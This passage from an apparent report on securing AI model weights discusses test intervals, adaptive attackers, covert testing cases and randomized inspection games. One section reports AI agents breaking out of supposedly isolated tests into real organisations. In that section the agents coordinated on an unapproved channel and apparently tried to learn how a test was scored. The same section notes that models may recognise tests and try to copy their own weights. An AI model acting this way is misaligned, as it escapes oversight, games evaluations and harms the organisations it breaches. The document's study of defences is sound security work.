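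Borrowing failure rates from industry is risky because a valve corrodes at a fairly steady pace, whereas a firewall rule stays correct until someone changes it. RVS, in a text on failure probabilities for software, describes the IEC 61508 measure as oriented mainly towards hardware and asks whether it relates to software at all. The measure can apply to software if λ is the rate at which people introduce mistakes, but that rate depends on the pace of change. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* cites a 2008 Shell standard under which a safety system needs a full functional test only every 8 to 12 years, and its programmable controllers need no strict separate test if strict procedures govern every change. An AI company that adds researchers, clusters and tools every month cannot use such a long interval. Its rate of mistakes will also jump during a reorganisation or a move between data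 centres, which is one reason to have such events trigger tests in addition to the scheduled ones.

Choosing a test interval that keeps the total cost low doesn't require a precise estimate of the fault rate, λ. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of four, the interval is wrong by a factor of two, and the total cost is 25 per cent above the minimum. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the total cost is about five times the minimum. A developer therefore needs to know the rate only to within a factor of ten or so, and thirty alarm-years of accurate records would usually be enough for that.

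### Intervals in card payments and government computing

Existing rules mostly state intervals without giving a calculation. The current version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), 4.0.1, requires companies that handle card payments to review logs daily and firewall rules every six months, according to Tevora's *PCI DSS Frequency Requirements*. Companies must also review all user accounts, including those of outside suppliers, at least every six months, according to Cloudaware's *All user accounts and related access privileges, including third-party/vendor accounts, are reviewed*. They must scan for known vulnerabilities at least every three months, and the standard recommends more frequent scans, according to Tenable's *PCI DSS v4.0 Overview*. They must run penetration tests every year and after significant changes, as *Monitoring and Testing [Req 10-11]* sets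 out, and service providers must check every six months that the network holding card data is still separate from the rest.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, is moving to much shorter intervals between checks. It has an older type of certification, Rev5, which dates from 2011, and a newer one, 20x, launched in 2025. It will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications in June 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Each type has classes from A to D, with stricter rules towards D. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires 20x providers to verify their machine-based resources at least every 7 days in Class B and every 3 days in Class C. Rev5 providers in Classes C and D must do so at least once a month. Providers must check anything that a machine cannot check, such as a written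 procedure, every three months.

| Rules | Account reviews | Automated scans or checks | Penetration tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | every 6 months | every 3 months | every year and after significant changes |
| FedRAMP Rev5, 2026 rules | the provider decides | monthly | no fixed interval |
| FedRAMP 20x, 2026 rules | "persistently" | every 7 days (Class B) or 3 days (Class C) | no fixed interval |
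| NIST SP 800-137 | the organisation decides | the organisation decides | the organisation decides |

FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* now leaves the interval for account reviews blank. The earlier rules for FedRAMP's most sensitive systems called for monthly reviews of privileged accounts and half-yearly reviews of the rest, according to Microsoft's *Configure identity access controls to meet FedRAMP High Impact level*. For 20x, FedRAMP asks providers in its *Key Security Indicators* (2026) to review persistently that each user and device can reach only what it needs. The automated checks may well cover permissions every few days, which would be an improvement, but a Rev5 provider now has more freedom to review its administrators' accounts rarely.

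FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* also no longer sets a frequency for penetration tests, which it treats as one way of detecting vulnerabilities. However, FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an outside assessor to examine penetration testing and account management every year in Class B, so a provider will probably need at least one penetration test a year. The assessor has to cover the remaining Rev5 controls only once every three years, the same interval as in the coverage example above, though FedRAMP would prefer providers to include all of them every year.

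SP 800-137, NIST's guide to continuous monitoring, sets no schedule for testing controls. The final edition is still *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011). NIST (2011) explains in a bulletin that "continuous" means often enough to support risk-based decisions, so even a yearly test could count if someone argued that the risk was low.

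FedRAMP makes a rough allowance for λ by having providers check resources more often if they are likely to drift. Class B providers should check those resources monthly and the rest every six months. Under the square-root formula, this sixfold difference would be right if the drift-prone resources failed 36 times as often as the rest, other things being equal. The Class D intervals are a week and a month, which would fit a failure ratio of nearly 20. Nobody appears to have measured either failure ratio.

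For model weights, the half-yearly account review in PCI DSS and the EU Code of Practice looks far too infrequent. A stale account would last three months on average before a review caught it, compared with a day and a half if accounts were checked every three days. The intervals in FedRAMP 20x are a better starting point, though FedRAMP chose them for cloud services in general and not for a file that a thief needs to copy only once.

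### What continuous checks catch and miss

FedRAMP (2026) judged that monthly scanning, which most Rev5 services still followed, was insufficient. It moved the deadline for those services to adopt its new detection rules from June 2027 to 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027. Testing more often than monthly is practical only if software does the checking. A program can compare every permission with the authorisation list each hour, and can check firewall rules, software versions and key expiry dates just as often.

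Periodic testing helps most with faults that persist. It can miss a fault that appears and disappears between two checks. If an engineer switches off the outbound data cap for eight hours to move a large file, a check every three days has an 11 per cent chance of detecting it, and a yearly test about 0.1 per cent. An hourly check would detect it, as would a log of every change to the cap, provided somebody reads the log.

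Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. A program that checks 1,000 accounts daily and wrongly flags one in 1,000 will raise 365 false alarms a year, compared with 100 real faults at the rate used earlier. Staff may start to close alerts unread, and real faults would again go unnoticed.

Software usually checks whether a setting is correct, but a control can fail even when its setting is correct. *Independent Verification and Validation* requires separate evidence that the setting is correct and that the control works. A provider has to show that its firewall rules are in place, and then that the firewall blocks traffic. With weights, the data cap can be set to 400 kilobytes an hour while a forgotten second cable carries traffic around the device. Only an attempt to send a decoy out would reveal that. The software also doesn't check whether the authorisation list itself is right,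 so it will report no fault if a manager put the wrong person on it. It cannot detect whether approvers read what they sign or whether there is a drive in somebody's desk.

Most of the open time may come from faults that software can't check for. AWS reports that a 2025–26 pilot of FedRAMP 20x required automated validation of at least 70 per cent of the security indicators. Suppose a provider automated exactly 70 per cent, with faults spread evenly over the indicators, and checked the automated part every three days and the rest every three months. At λ = 0.1 the total open time would be 0.4 per cent. More than nine-tenths of it would come from the part that people check, so running the software every hour would barely reduce the total.

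People therefore still need to run scheduled tests, but they can concentrate on what the software cannot detect. If a team spends its two weeks comparing lists of accounts by hand, it repeats a check that a program ran that morning.

### When the checker fails

An automated checker reports no faults both when it has stopped working and when the system has none. Suppose an hourly checker fails silently once every two years on average, and somebody tests the checker itself once a year. While the checker worked, a control with λ = 0.1 would be open for only 0.0006 per cent of the time. But a fault that arises after the checker has failed lasts until the yearly test, which raises the open time to about 0.7 per cent. That is worse than having no checker and testing the control by hand every month. Testing the checker monthly reduces the open time to less than 0.01 per cent.

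*Vulnerability Detection and Response* requires providers to treat a failure of their detection process as a vulnerability, which gives it a deadline and an owner, but someone must first notice the failure. A regular "still running" signal, with an alarm when the signal stops, will reveal a program that has crashed, but not one that runs on schedule after losing permission to read a storage system and reports zero faults there. The program's report should therefore state how many accounts and systems the program examined, so that a sudden drop stands out.

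The most direct way to test the checker is to plant a fault. A tester gives an expired account access to a decoy file, tells only the small informed group, and measures how long the checker takes to flag it. The tester should plant different faults in different systems, because finding the same stale account every month shows only that the checker can find that account. Each planted fault needs an expiry date, as a test account does.

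Attackers could also target the checker, since it holds a list of who can reach the weights and which settings are currently wrong. FedRAMP advises providers not to weaken a system's security to make scanning easier. For weights, this means giving the checker an account that can read permissions but not the weight files. Different administrators should run the checker and the controls it checks, so that one mistaken update or dishonest employee can't both weaken a control and stop the checker from reporting it.

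## Why does a passed test prove less against an attacker who adapts?

The formulas for test intervals assume that faults arise regardless of what the testers do. For example, an account goes stale when its owner leaves, and this happens at the same rate whether testers check accounts every week or never. But a thief can find out which accounts the testers check and use one they don't.

Suppose several routes lead to the weights. Let pᵢ be the chance that an attempt by route i succeeds, and qᵢ the chance that the next attempt uses that route. Then

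chance that the next attempt succeeds = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃ + …

In an accidental leak, such as when an employee copies a folder without knowing it contains weights, the q's depend on how people work, and the developer's tests don't change them. In a theft, the q's depend on what the thief knows about the p's and about the tests. A thief who knows every p will take the route with the highest one, so the chance of success is that p. An average can't exceed its largest member, so an informed thief does at least as well as someone who picks a route at random.

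### Three routes to one file

Suppose a thief can reach the weights through the network, a careless approver, or the backup drives. At first, the network is the weakest route. Testers discover this, and the developer rebuilds the network controls. Later, the developer also improves its handling of the drives.

| | At first | After the network repair | After the drive repair too |
|---|---|---|---|
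| Success through the network | 30% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Success through an approver | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Success through the drives | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| Someone who picks a route at random | 20% | 10% | 3.7% |
| A thief who picks the weakest route | 30% | 20% | 10% |

After the network repair, the testers make 300 attempts through the network and all of them fail. By the rule of three, they can be 95 per cent confident that the network lets through at most 1 per cent of such attempts. That conclusion is correct, but the thief now goes for the drives instead and succeeds one time in five. The thief's overall chance of success has fallen by only a third, even though the network has become 300 times safer.

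More clean trials on the network would not change the thief's chance of success, but ten attempts on the drives would have had an 89 per cent chance of revealing the weakness there. A tester looking for faults can reasonably concentrate on the control that fails most often, but against a thief it is better to try every route a few times before trying any of them hundreds of times.

The repair was still worth making, since it cut the thief's chance of success from 30 per cent to 20. But a repair can do harm if it leads the developer to neglect another route. If the company had cut the staff who search people on their way out, and the chance of success using the drives had risen to 35 per cent, the thief would be better off than before the repair, even though the network test results would still be excellent.

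The rule of three requires attempts that are randomly sampled and independent of each other. A thief's attempts are neither, because the thief picks occasions when the control is likely to fail and learns from each failed attempt.

For the same reason, evidence from past passes doesn't build up for attacks as it does for faults. Ten years of passed tests are good evidence that an alarm rarely breaks, but ten years of failed red-team attacks on a network show only that those teams' methods didn't work, and the next thief may use a different one. To show that no route succeeds more than 5 per cent of the time, a tester needs 59 trials on each route without a successful attack. RAND lists 38 attack vectors, so testing them all would take 2,242 trials, which would still cover only the listed routes and the methods the testers know.

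This problem affects some controls less because they limit many routes at once. The outbound data cap counts hidden data too, so passing a test of the cap is better evidence of how it would work against a thief who adapts than passing a test of a filter that looks for particular disguises.

### The dispute over calculating the risk of an attack

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for accidents in nuclear reactors. They list what can break, estimate how likely each failure is, and combine the estimates. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied the method to terrorism, using the formula

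risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

The risk formula multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs) and consequence (the loss if it succeeds). The risk budget for thefts of weights likewise multiplies the number of attempts a year, the chance that each succeeds and the loss from a theft, so criticism of the formula applies to the budget too.

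Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that the formula can mislead people about where to spend money on defence, partly because it ignores correlations between the three factors. For instance, attackers tend to choose vulnerable targets. Such correlations can reverse the formula's ranking of risks.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the method in 2010, arguing that estimating the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating that of an earthquake, because both estimates depend on what we currently know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can learn the estimate and respond to it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top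 two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, and carries out the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Similarly, if a test plan that gives most of its hours to the most likely routes leaked, attackers could choose a route that was tested less.

Even a secret ranking can mislead if the attacker knows something that the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox give an invented record of past attacks of two types, A and B, by skilled and ordinary attackers:

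| | Successes of type A | Successes of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is easier than A for both groups, but it looks safer in the bottom row because skilled attackers have seldom tried it. A defender who sees only that row will conclude that A is four times as dangerous and strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences push everyone towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. A developer's log of attempted intrusions can mislead in the same way, because it rarely shows how skilled each intruder was.

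Another of the paper's examples is about dividing a defence budget. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B 60 per cent, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000 each. The formula predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should spend the whole budget on B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, concentrating on B saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the budget saves 576,000. If the attacker can learn very little, concentrating on B is still better. The best defence therefore depends on how much the attacker can find out, which the formula leaves out.

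Ezell answered in a letter to the journal, and Brown and Cox (2011) responded point by point in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell claimed that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack. Ezell also complained that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

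Ezell also pointed to a US military system for forecasting crises that had to reach 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which found that simple models could come close to that target by relying heavily on past events. A model that relies only on the past misses the start and end of every conflict. A forecast of "no theft this year" would have a good record for the same reason, but would be wrong in the year a theft happened.

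Brown and Cox are right about a fixed probability of attack. But their examples only show that the formula can go wrong, without showing how often it does, and their remark that better analysis "is easy" seems optimistic. A company with a limited budget has to compare the routes an attacker could take, and any alternative to the formula needs estimates of how vulnerable each route is. Officials kept the formula anyway. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a review by the auditors who work for the US Congress, found that the agency responsible for airport screening still scored attack scenarios every year on threat, vulnerability and consequence. The auditors did not object to this, but they criticised one of the agency's offices for relying on its own judgement instead of risk information.

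Cox suggested a compromise that suits model weights. As quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, he has the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then use those predictions to choose a defence. A developer can keep its estimates of vulnerability and loss, but should not assume that attackers will divide their attempts among the routes in fixed proportions. The risk budget should use the chance of success on the weakest route, because the average over all routes will be too low.

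### Covert tests at US airports

Real attackers rarely publish their success rates, so the best evidence of how far tests can overstate security comes from comparing different tests of the same defences. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at about 440 US airports, sends undercover testers through its checkpoints with hidden weapons and imitation bombs. Some testers are local TSA staff who test the screeners at their own airport, and others visit from headquarters, but both groups have run the same scenarios.

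The two groups should find similar detection rates if each measures how screeners ordinarily perform. GAO compared them across 12,000 tests in the 2017 financial year and about 3,600 in the first half of 2018. The groups' results for checked baggage were close enough. At the checkpoints, the local testers recorded higher detection rates in all three half-years, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit for reliable results. The rates are classified, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was.

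GAO's auditors also watched 22 of these tests. Screeners passed every local test the auditors saw, and failed numerous tests by the headquarters team. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always hid the item in the same bag. Some of the gap may have other causes, since around 80 local teams built their own test items and some of those items were probably easier to spot. Nevertheless, the TSA was reporting the local detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of screeners' performance.

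Another TSA office had redesigned its tests to keep them secret. Its teams told the airport's security director only just before they began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after one round, because word spreads once the screeners at one checkpoint know about a test. They also waited a set period before returning to an airport. The office chose airports at random so its findings would apply to other airports. For one scenario, it ran 280 tests at larger airports.

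The inspector general of DHS, who is independent of the TSA, tested the checkpoints separately. *TSA* (Roth, 2015), his testimony to Congress, describes multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes by auditors with no special knowledge or training. The results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight. The failures involved technology, procedures and people, and some layers of security were missing. Because the auditors tried to get through the whole checkpoint, they could find missing layers that a test of the X-ray machine alone could not have revealed. His office had also found in 2014 that baggage screening had not improved since 2009, although the government had spent more than $550 million on it over that period.

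The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) again reported weaknesses in screeners and equipment. After four rounds of covert tests in five years, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) told Congress that the problems were persistent.

In the local tests, the screeners recognised the test and behaved differently, so the results did not show how they normally performed. An attacker who adapts adds a second error by avoiding the conditions under which the defence passed. Even the headquarters tests used scenarios written in advance, so a real attacker could look for something that no scenario covered.

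### The Y-12 nuclear site

Y-12, a complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores enriched uranium and dismantles nuclear weapons. On 26 June 2003, its guards defended it against a mock attack in four scenarios. The test was meant to provide realistic data for the site's security plan, according to *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General. But the inspector general called the results "tainted and unreliable" because two members of the guard force had seen computer simulations of all four scenarios shortly beforehand, according to findings quoted in POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New*.

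The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reports that more than 30 current and former guards described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s. In earlier years, guards had learned which building and wall the mock attackers would choose, what their target was, and whether they would stage a diversion. *Guards Cheated Nuke Security Drills* (2004) adds that managers replaced less prepared guards with their best ones for the tests. The site rated the guard company's work "outstanding" and paid it $2.2 million in award fees for the period that included the 2003 test.

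The records therefore showed two decades of passes. If the guards knew before a test which wall would be attacked, a pass showed only that they could defend a wall with that advance knowledge.

On 28 July 2012, three protesters broke into Y-12 and reached the building that holds the uranium. They were far weaker than the armed attackers the site prepares for. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) described multiple system failures, including inept responses to alarms, poorly maintained equipment and too much reliance on stopgap measures. Oak Ridge Today's *IG report finds multiple system failures at Y-12, inept alarm responses* (2012) quotes the finding that both the contractor's management and federal oversight had missed early signs of trouble. The breach shows that the site's oversight, which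 included the tests, had not revealed how badly the guards would respond to a real alarm, although it does not prove that the leaked tests caused the failures nine years later.

The department ordered a full inspection, which began on 27 August. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), inspectors found a copy of the next day's guard test in a patrol vehicle two nights later. The government had sent the test in an encrypted email to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a training aid, according to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*. The employees said they had not noticed the words "Test Key" in the heading. They also said they had not meant to cheat, which the inspector general doubted but could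 not disprove.

The encryption protected the email in transit but didn't control what its recipients did with it. A red team's plan for testing weight storage could leak just as easily.

### Red teams on computer networks

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, attacks organisations' networks at their request and publishes some of the results without naming the organisation. *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* (2023) describes one such test, on a large operator of critical infrastructure with several sites and, in CISA's judgement, a mature approach to security. CISA's team gained lasting access and moved between the sites. The operator never noticed, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

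Multi-factor authentication stopped the team from entering one sensitive system, and the assessment ended before the team could carry out a workable plan against a second. A summary that said only "the team did not enter the sensitive systems" would be true, but it would omit that a thief with another month might have got into the second.

*Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, 2024) describes an assessment in which the testing team first got in through access that an outside company had left behind after an earlier security test. The earlier test's results could not have covered this route because the test itself had created it. The team then took control of the organisation's main network and reached several sensitive systems.

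The cases CISA publishes are selected, so they don't establish how often red teams succeed in general. They do show that an organisation can have good controls and still be unable to detect an intruder who moves between them.

### Defences around AI systems

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that most of the AI defences it examined had done well in fixed tests but failed against attackers who adapted to them.

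In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved channel, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test was scored. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of which was in April.

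These incidents were failures of isolation, and no published account of them describes a theft of weights. They matter for access controls because in each case people relied on a boundary that did not hold. In Anthropic's case, a simple attempt to reach an outside system before the first run would probably have revealed the misconfiguration. A developer that keeps its weights on an "isolated" network makes the same kind of assumption, and should have someone try to get out of that network.

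The number of agents matters too. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 70 per cent. Agents that share what they learn may well do better than independent ones, because each can avoid repeating the others' failures. A test by a human red team of six people is therefore weak evidence about an attack on this scale.

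A model that tries to copy its own weights may also recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. If a model doesn't try to copy decoy weights, it may be well behaved or may have recognised the decoy. The developer learns more by testing whether the barrier stops a determined attempt, as it would with a human employee whose intentions it cannot know.

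### What a red team's failure supports

A red team's result supports a claim about that team, given its skill, access, budget, time and goal, the routes open to it and who knew about the test. The claim might be: "Between 2 March and 30 April, six penetration testers tried and failed to copy 1 per cent of a decoy. Each had at least five years' experience. They had an engineer's login, the full design documents and a budget of €400,000, and could choose any route except bribery and violence. Four members of staff knew of the test."

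If any of these is missing, a reader can't judge the result. For example, "An outside team failed to steal the weights" could describe two people working from a hotel for a week. Nuclear sites avoid some of this vagueness by defining the attacker in advance. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of Implementation of Corrective Actions Resulting From Force-on-Force Performance Tests* (2003), mock attacks follow scenarios based on a "design basis threat", a standard description of the attacker a site must be able to defeat. The Security Goal in the EU Code of Practice could serve the same purpose for weights. The two-person team has fewer people and less money than the Code's minimum attacker.

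A passed test does not show that theft is unlikely, because the whole exercise is only one trial. It is also weak evidence about stronger attackers, since no affordable red team can directly imitate the operations that the draft SL5 standard considers. A developer can narrow the gap by giving the team things these attackers would eventually obtain, such as the source code or a cooperative insider, so that it can spend its time on the remaining steps. If a well-informed team with an insider's help still fails, that is stronger evidence of security than a failure by outsiders who spent most of their time working out where the weights were kept.

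When a test team gets past the controls, the result proves more if the team was weak. The inspector general's auditors had no special training, so when they got through the checkpoints, they showed that doing so didn't take an expert. A failed attempt proves more if the team was strong, so a developer that hires a cheap, unskilled team learns very little when that team fails.

A success also gives an upper limit on the effort a theft requires. If the team copies the decoy after three weeks, a theft takes at most three weeks for people with the same skills and access. Failure after eight weeks gives no lower limit, because another team might have found a quicker way on its first day. Reports should state which routes the team tried, how far it got on each, and whether a control stopped it or time ran out. The next team can then start with the unfinished routes instead of repeating the ones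 that failed. The list of attempted routes grows from test to test, but the passes can't be added up into a probability.

Every claim of this kind also depends on assumptions, such as that the team found all the copies or that the decoy had the same protection as the real weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit findings list their assumptions and the conditions under which they are valid, and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. If the developer copied its weights to a new data centre in May, the claim from March and April would no longer cover all of them, and under that rule the developer could not quote it as if it did.

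## When should tests take place if the attacker can learn the schedule?

A thief can choose the best day to steal the weights as well as the weakest route to them. Suppose a developer tests its controls every 90 days and a theft leaves traces for 30 days, such as a temporary account that the thief later deletes or log entries that the system keeps for a month. A test within those 30 days reveals the theft.

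If tests run every 90 days and the traces of a theft disappear after 30, a thief who knows the schedule can escape every test by starting just after one. The traces will be gone 60 days before the next test. If the thief doesn't know the schedule and starts on an arbitrary day, there is a one in three chance that a test will take place while the traces remain. But a single leaked calendar, or a single test that the thief notices, reveals all the later dates.

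The developer can instead choose the dates at random, for example with a daily draw that has a 1 in 90 chance of ordering a test. The gaps still average 90 days, and the chance that a test falls within 30 days of the theft is

1 − e^(−30/90) ≈ 28 per cent.

Random testing gives a slightly lower chance of detection than a fixed schedule that stays secret, because random tests sometimes bunch together. However, that chance stays the same even if the thief has read the procedure and watched every past test, since no draw depends on earlier ones. This assumes that a test within the 30 days always finds the traces. If tests find them only half the time, the chance of detection falls to 15 per cent.

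### The price of surprise

Random dates are worse for ordinary faults. With a test every 90 days, a fault lasts 45 days on average (half the interval). With random tests it lasts 90, because the next test is always 90 days away on average, including on the day the fault arises. Some gaps are much longer than others, and a fault is more likely to begin in a long one. In general,

average life of a fault = average of (gap²) ÷ (2 × average gap).

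With equal gaps this is 8,100/180, or 45 days. With random gaps the average square is twice as large, so the result doubles.

The next table compares five ways to schedule about four tests a year. In each case, the attacker knows the scheduling rules and the date of every past test, and waits for the best moment to steal the weights.

| Schedule | Chance of catching the thief | Average life of a fault |
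|---|---|---|
| every 90 days | 0% | 45 days |
| one random day in each 90-day quarter | 0% | 53 days |
| every 180 days, plus random tests that average one per 180 days | 15% | 66 days |
| random, but never more than 180 days after the last test | 23% | 67 days |
| fully random | 28% | 90 days |

Testing on a random day in each quarter gives no protection against a patient thief. If the test comes on day 10, the thief has at least 80 free days. Random tests with a maximum gap between them do much better. They leave faults open about as long as the half-fixed plan does but catch more thieves, because the deadline forces only about one test in five and the rest are surprises. *Statistical Constraints* (2014), a paper on automated planning, shows that software can build such schedules. It has five inspectors visit each site every five days on average, at nearly random intervals and with a limit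 on the longest gap.

A developer can avoid most of the trade-off by combining automated checks on a fixed schedule with surprise tests carried out by people. Software can look for stale permissions and wrong settings every few hours, so the long random gaps between surprise tests prolong only the faults that software can't detect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, considers both periodic reviews and unannounced random spot checks. Periodic reviews are easier to plan, and evaluators can compare the findings over time.

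Unpredictable test dates matter most when a theft is quick and leaves few lasting traces. If copying the weights takes more than 90 days, a test every 90 days is certain to fall during the theft, even if the thief knows the dates. Random tests with the same average gap would miss a 90-day theft 37 per cent of the time. Keeping logs for longer also makes a fixed schedule more effective. A developer that keeps its logs for 120 days instead of 30 can find any logged theft with a fixed test every 90 days, and storing logs is cheap.

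Some evidence suggests that people exploit predictable checks. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment in which inspectors enforced a restriction on sales of hake, a fish, and varied the frequency and predictability of their visits to each market. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often where visits were both frequent and predictable as they did anywhere else. More tests on a regular schedule also give a thief more chances to learn the schedule, so a developer that tests more often has more reason to vary the dates.

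Random timing also makes staffing harder. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) notes that managers can hardly schedule staff for random times without leaving them idle in between. It also recommends an automated draw over letting guards choose. This makes sense for testing access controls on weights too, because a person picking "random" dates will probably avoid weekends and holidays.

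### Inspection games

Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone with a reason to break the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a classic version by Dresher. The inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The other player can count the inspections and breaks the rules in at most one period.

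Suppose a developer can run one test in two months. A thief who waits through the first month can act freely in the second if the test has already happened, but will otherwise face it then. The developer's best plan is to pick the month by tossing a coin, which stops the thief half the time. When the thief cares only about success, the same reasoning extends to m tests in n months. Each month, the developer should test with a probability equal to the tests left divided by the months left. The thief then fails with probability m/n, so four tests in 12 months stop one theft in three.

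That result depends on the game ending after the last month. A thief who can wait until next year waits for the four tests to finish, then acts in any month that remains. A fixed number of tests per year is therefore a weakness if the thief can count them. The daily draw avoids this weakness because it has no quota.

*Recursive Inspection Games* also covers a result by Maschler. If the inspector can commit to a random plan in advance, the other player obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A developer could do this by announcing the odds of a test but not the dates. Whether that deters a thief depends on how much they would lose if caught. At a 28 per cent chance of being caught, that loss has to exceed about 2.5 times the gain from a successful theft. Prison might well deter an employee, but a foreign intelligence agency loses little when someone discovers its work.

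Other versions of the game account for how long a violation goes undetected. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) recounts that Avenhaus and Canty studied inspections where timeliness matters, and that Diamond treated inspection in 1982 as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. A minimax plan in such a game makes the worst case as mild as possible.

Suppose a developer runs a full test at the end of every year and one extra test during it, and the harm from a theft or fault grows with each day before discovery. If the extra test always comes at mid-year, a thief can start just after either test and have half a year before discovery. The minimax plan picks the extra test's date at random from the first 63 per cent of the year (1 − 1/e), with a probability density of 1/(1 − x) at a fraction x of the year. The thief then has at most 134 days on average, down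 from about 183, while an ordinary fault lasts 110 days on average, up from 91. This trade-off is good for the developer, but only if the thief can't tell when the extra test has taken place.

### FlipIt

FlipIt, a game that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2013, models attacks that nobody notices. According to *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015), an attack on the security company RSA prompted the game. Two players compete for one resource, such as a password, and each tries to control it for as long as possible. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, but each move reduces that player's payoff. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) explains that neither player knows who is in control until they move.

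Suppose a developer resets a password every 90 days and a thief steals it again every 90 days. If the thief knows the dates and acts just after each reset, the thief has the current password almost all the time. If the resets come at random times, still 90 days apart on average, and the thief can't tell when they happen, the thief has it only 63 per cent of the time. Some of the thefts then yield a password the thief already has.

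The original paper's results were less complete for players who learn during the game. *QFlip* (2019) reports that van Dijk and colleagues' adaptive strategy, Greedy, was the best reply to both periodic and random play but isn't always optimal, and that they left open how to design general adaptive strategies.

Only some of the assumptions in these games hold for model weights:

| Assumption | Game | Does it hold for weights? |
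|---|---|---|
| a reset takes control away from the thief | FlipIt | yes for passwords and keys, no for copied weights |
| neither side sees the other's moves | FlipIt | often for thefts, less often for tests, which staff talk about |
| nobody can hold part of the resource | FlipIt | no, a quarter of the file may be enough |
| the thief acts at most once | Dresher | roughly, since one theft is enough |
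| the game ends after a known number of periods | Dresher | no, a thief can wait |
| loss grows with the time before discovery | FlipIt, games about delay | yes for a lasting foothold, only partly for a finished copy |

FlipIt is therefore useful for deciding when to replace keys and passwords, but it can't show how to limit the harm once someone has copied the weights. An extension called FlipThem covers several resources at once. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes one variant in which the attacker has to capture all the resources and another in which capturing any one is enough. The first resembles weights protected by independent layers, and the second resembles weights stored in multiple copies.

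### Must a test come before the thief can use the weights?

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it bases its inspection intervals on how soon diverted material could become a bomb. It aims to detect diversion within one month for material that could go into a weapon fairly directly, such as separated plutonium. The goal is three months if such material is still in used reactor fuel, and a year for material that needs much more processing, such as low-enriched uranium.

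According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the state has already built every facility it needs, tested the process with substitute materials and assembled the non-nuclear parts. The time allowed for detection should then roughly equal the time needed to convert the material. The agency may accept a longer time if it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

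Under pessimistic assumptions, a thief already has the chips and software to run the model and has practised on a free one, so the stolen model could be running within hours. People can't test every control every few hours, so on this reasoning periodic tests come too late to matter.

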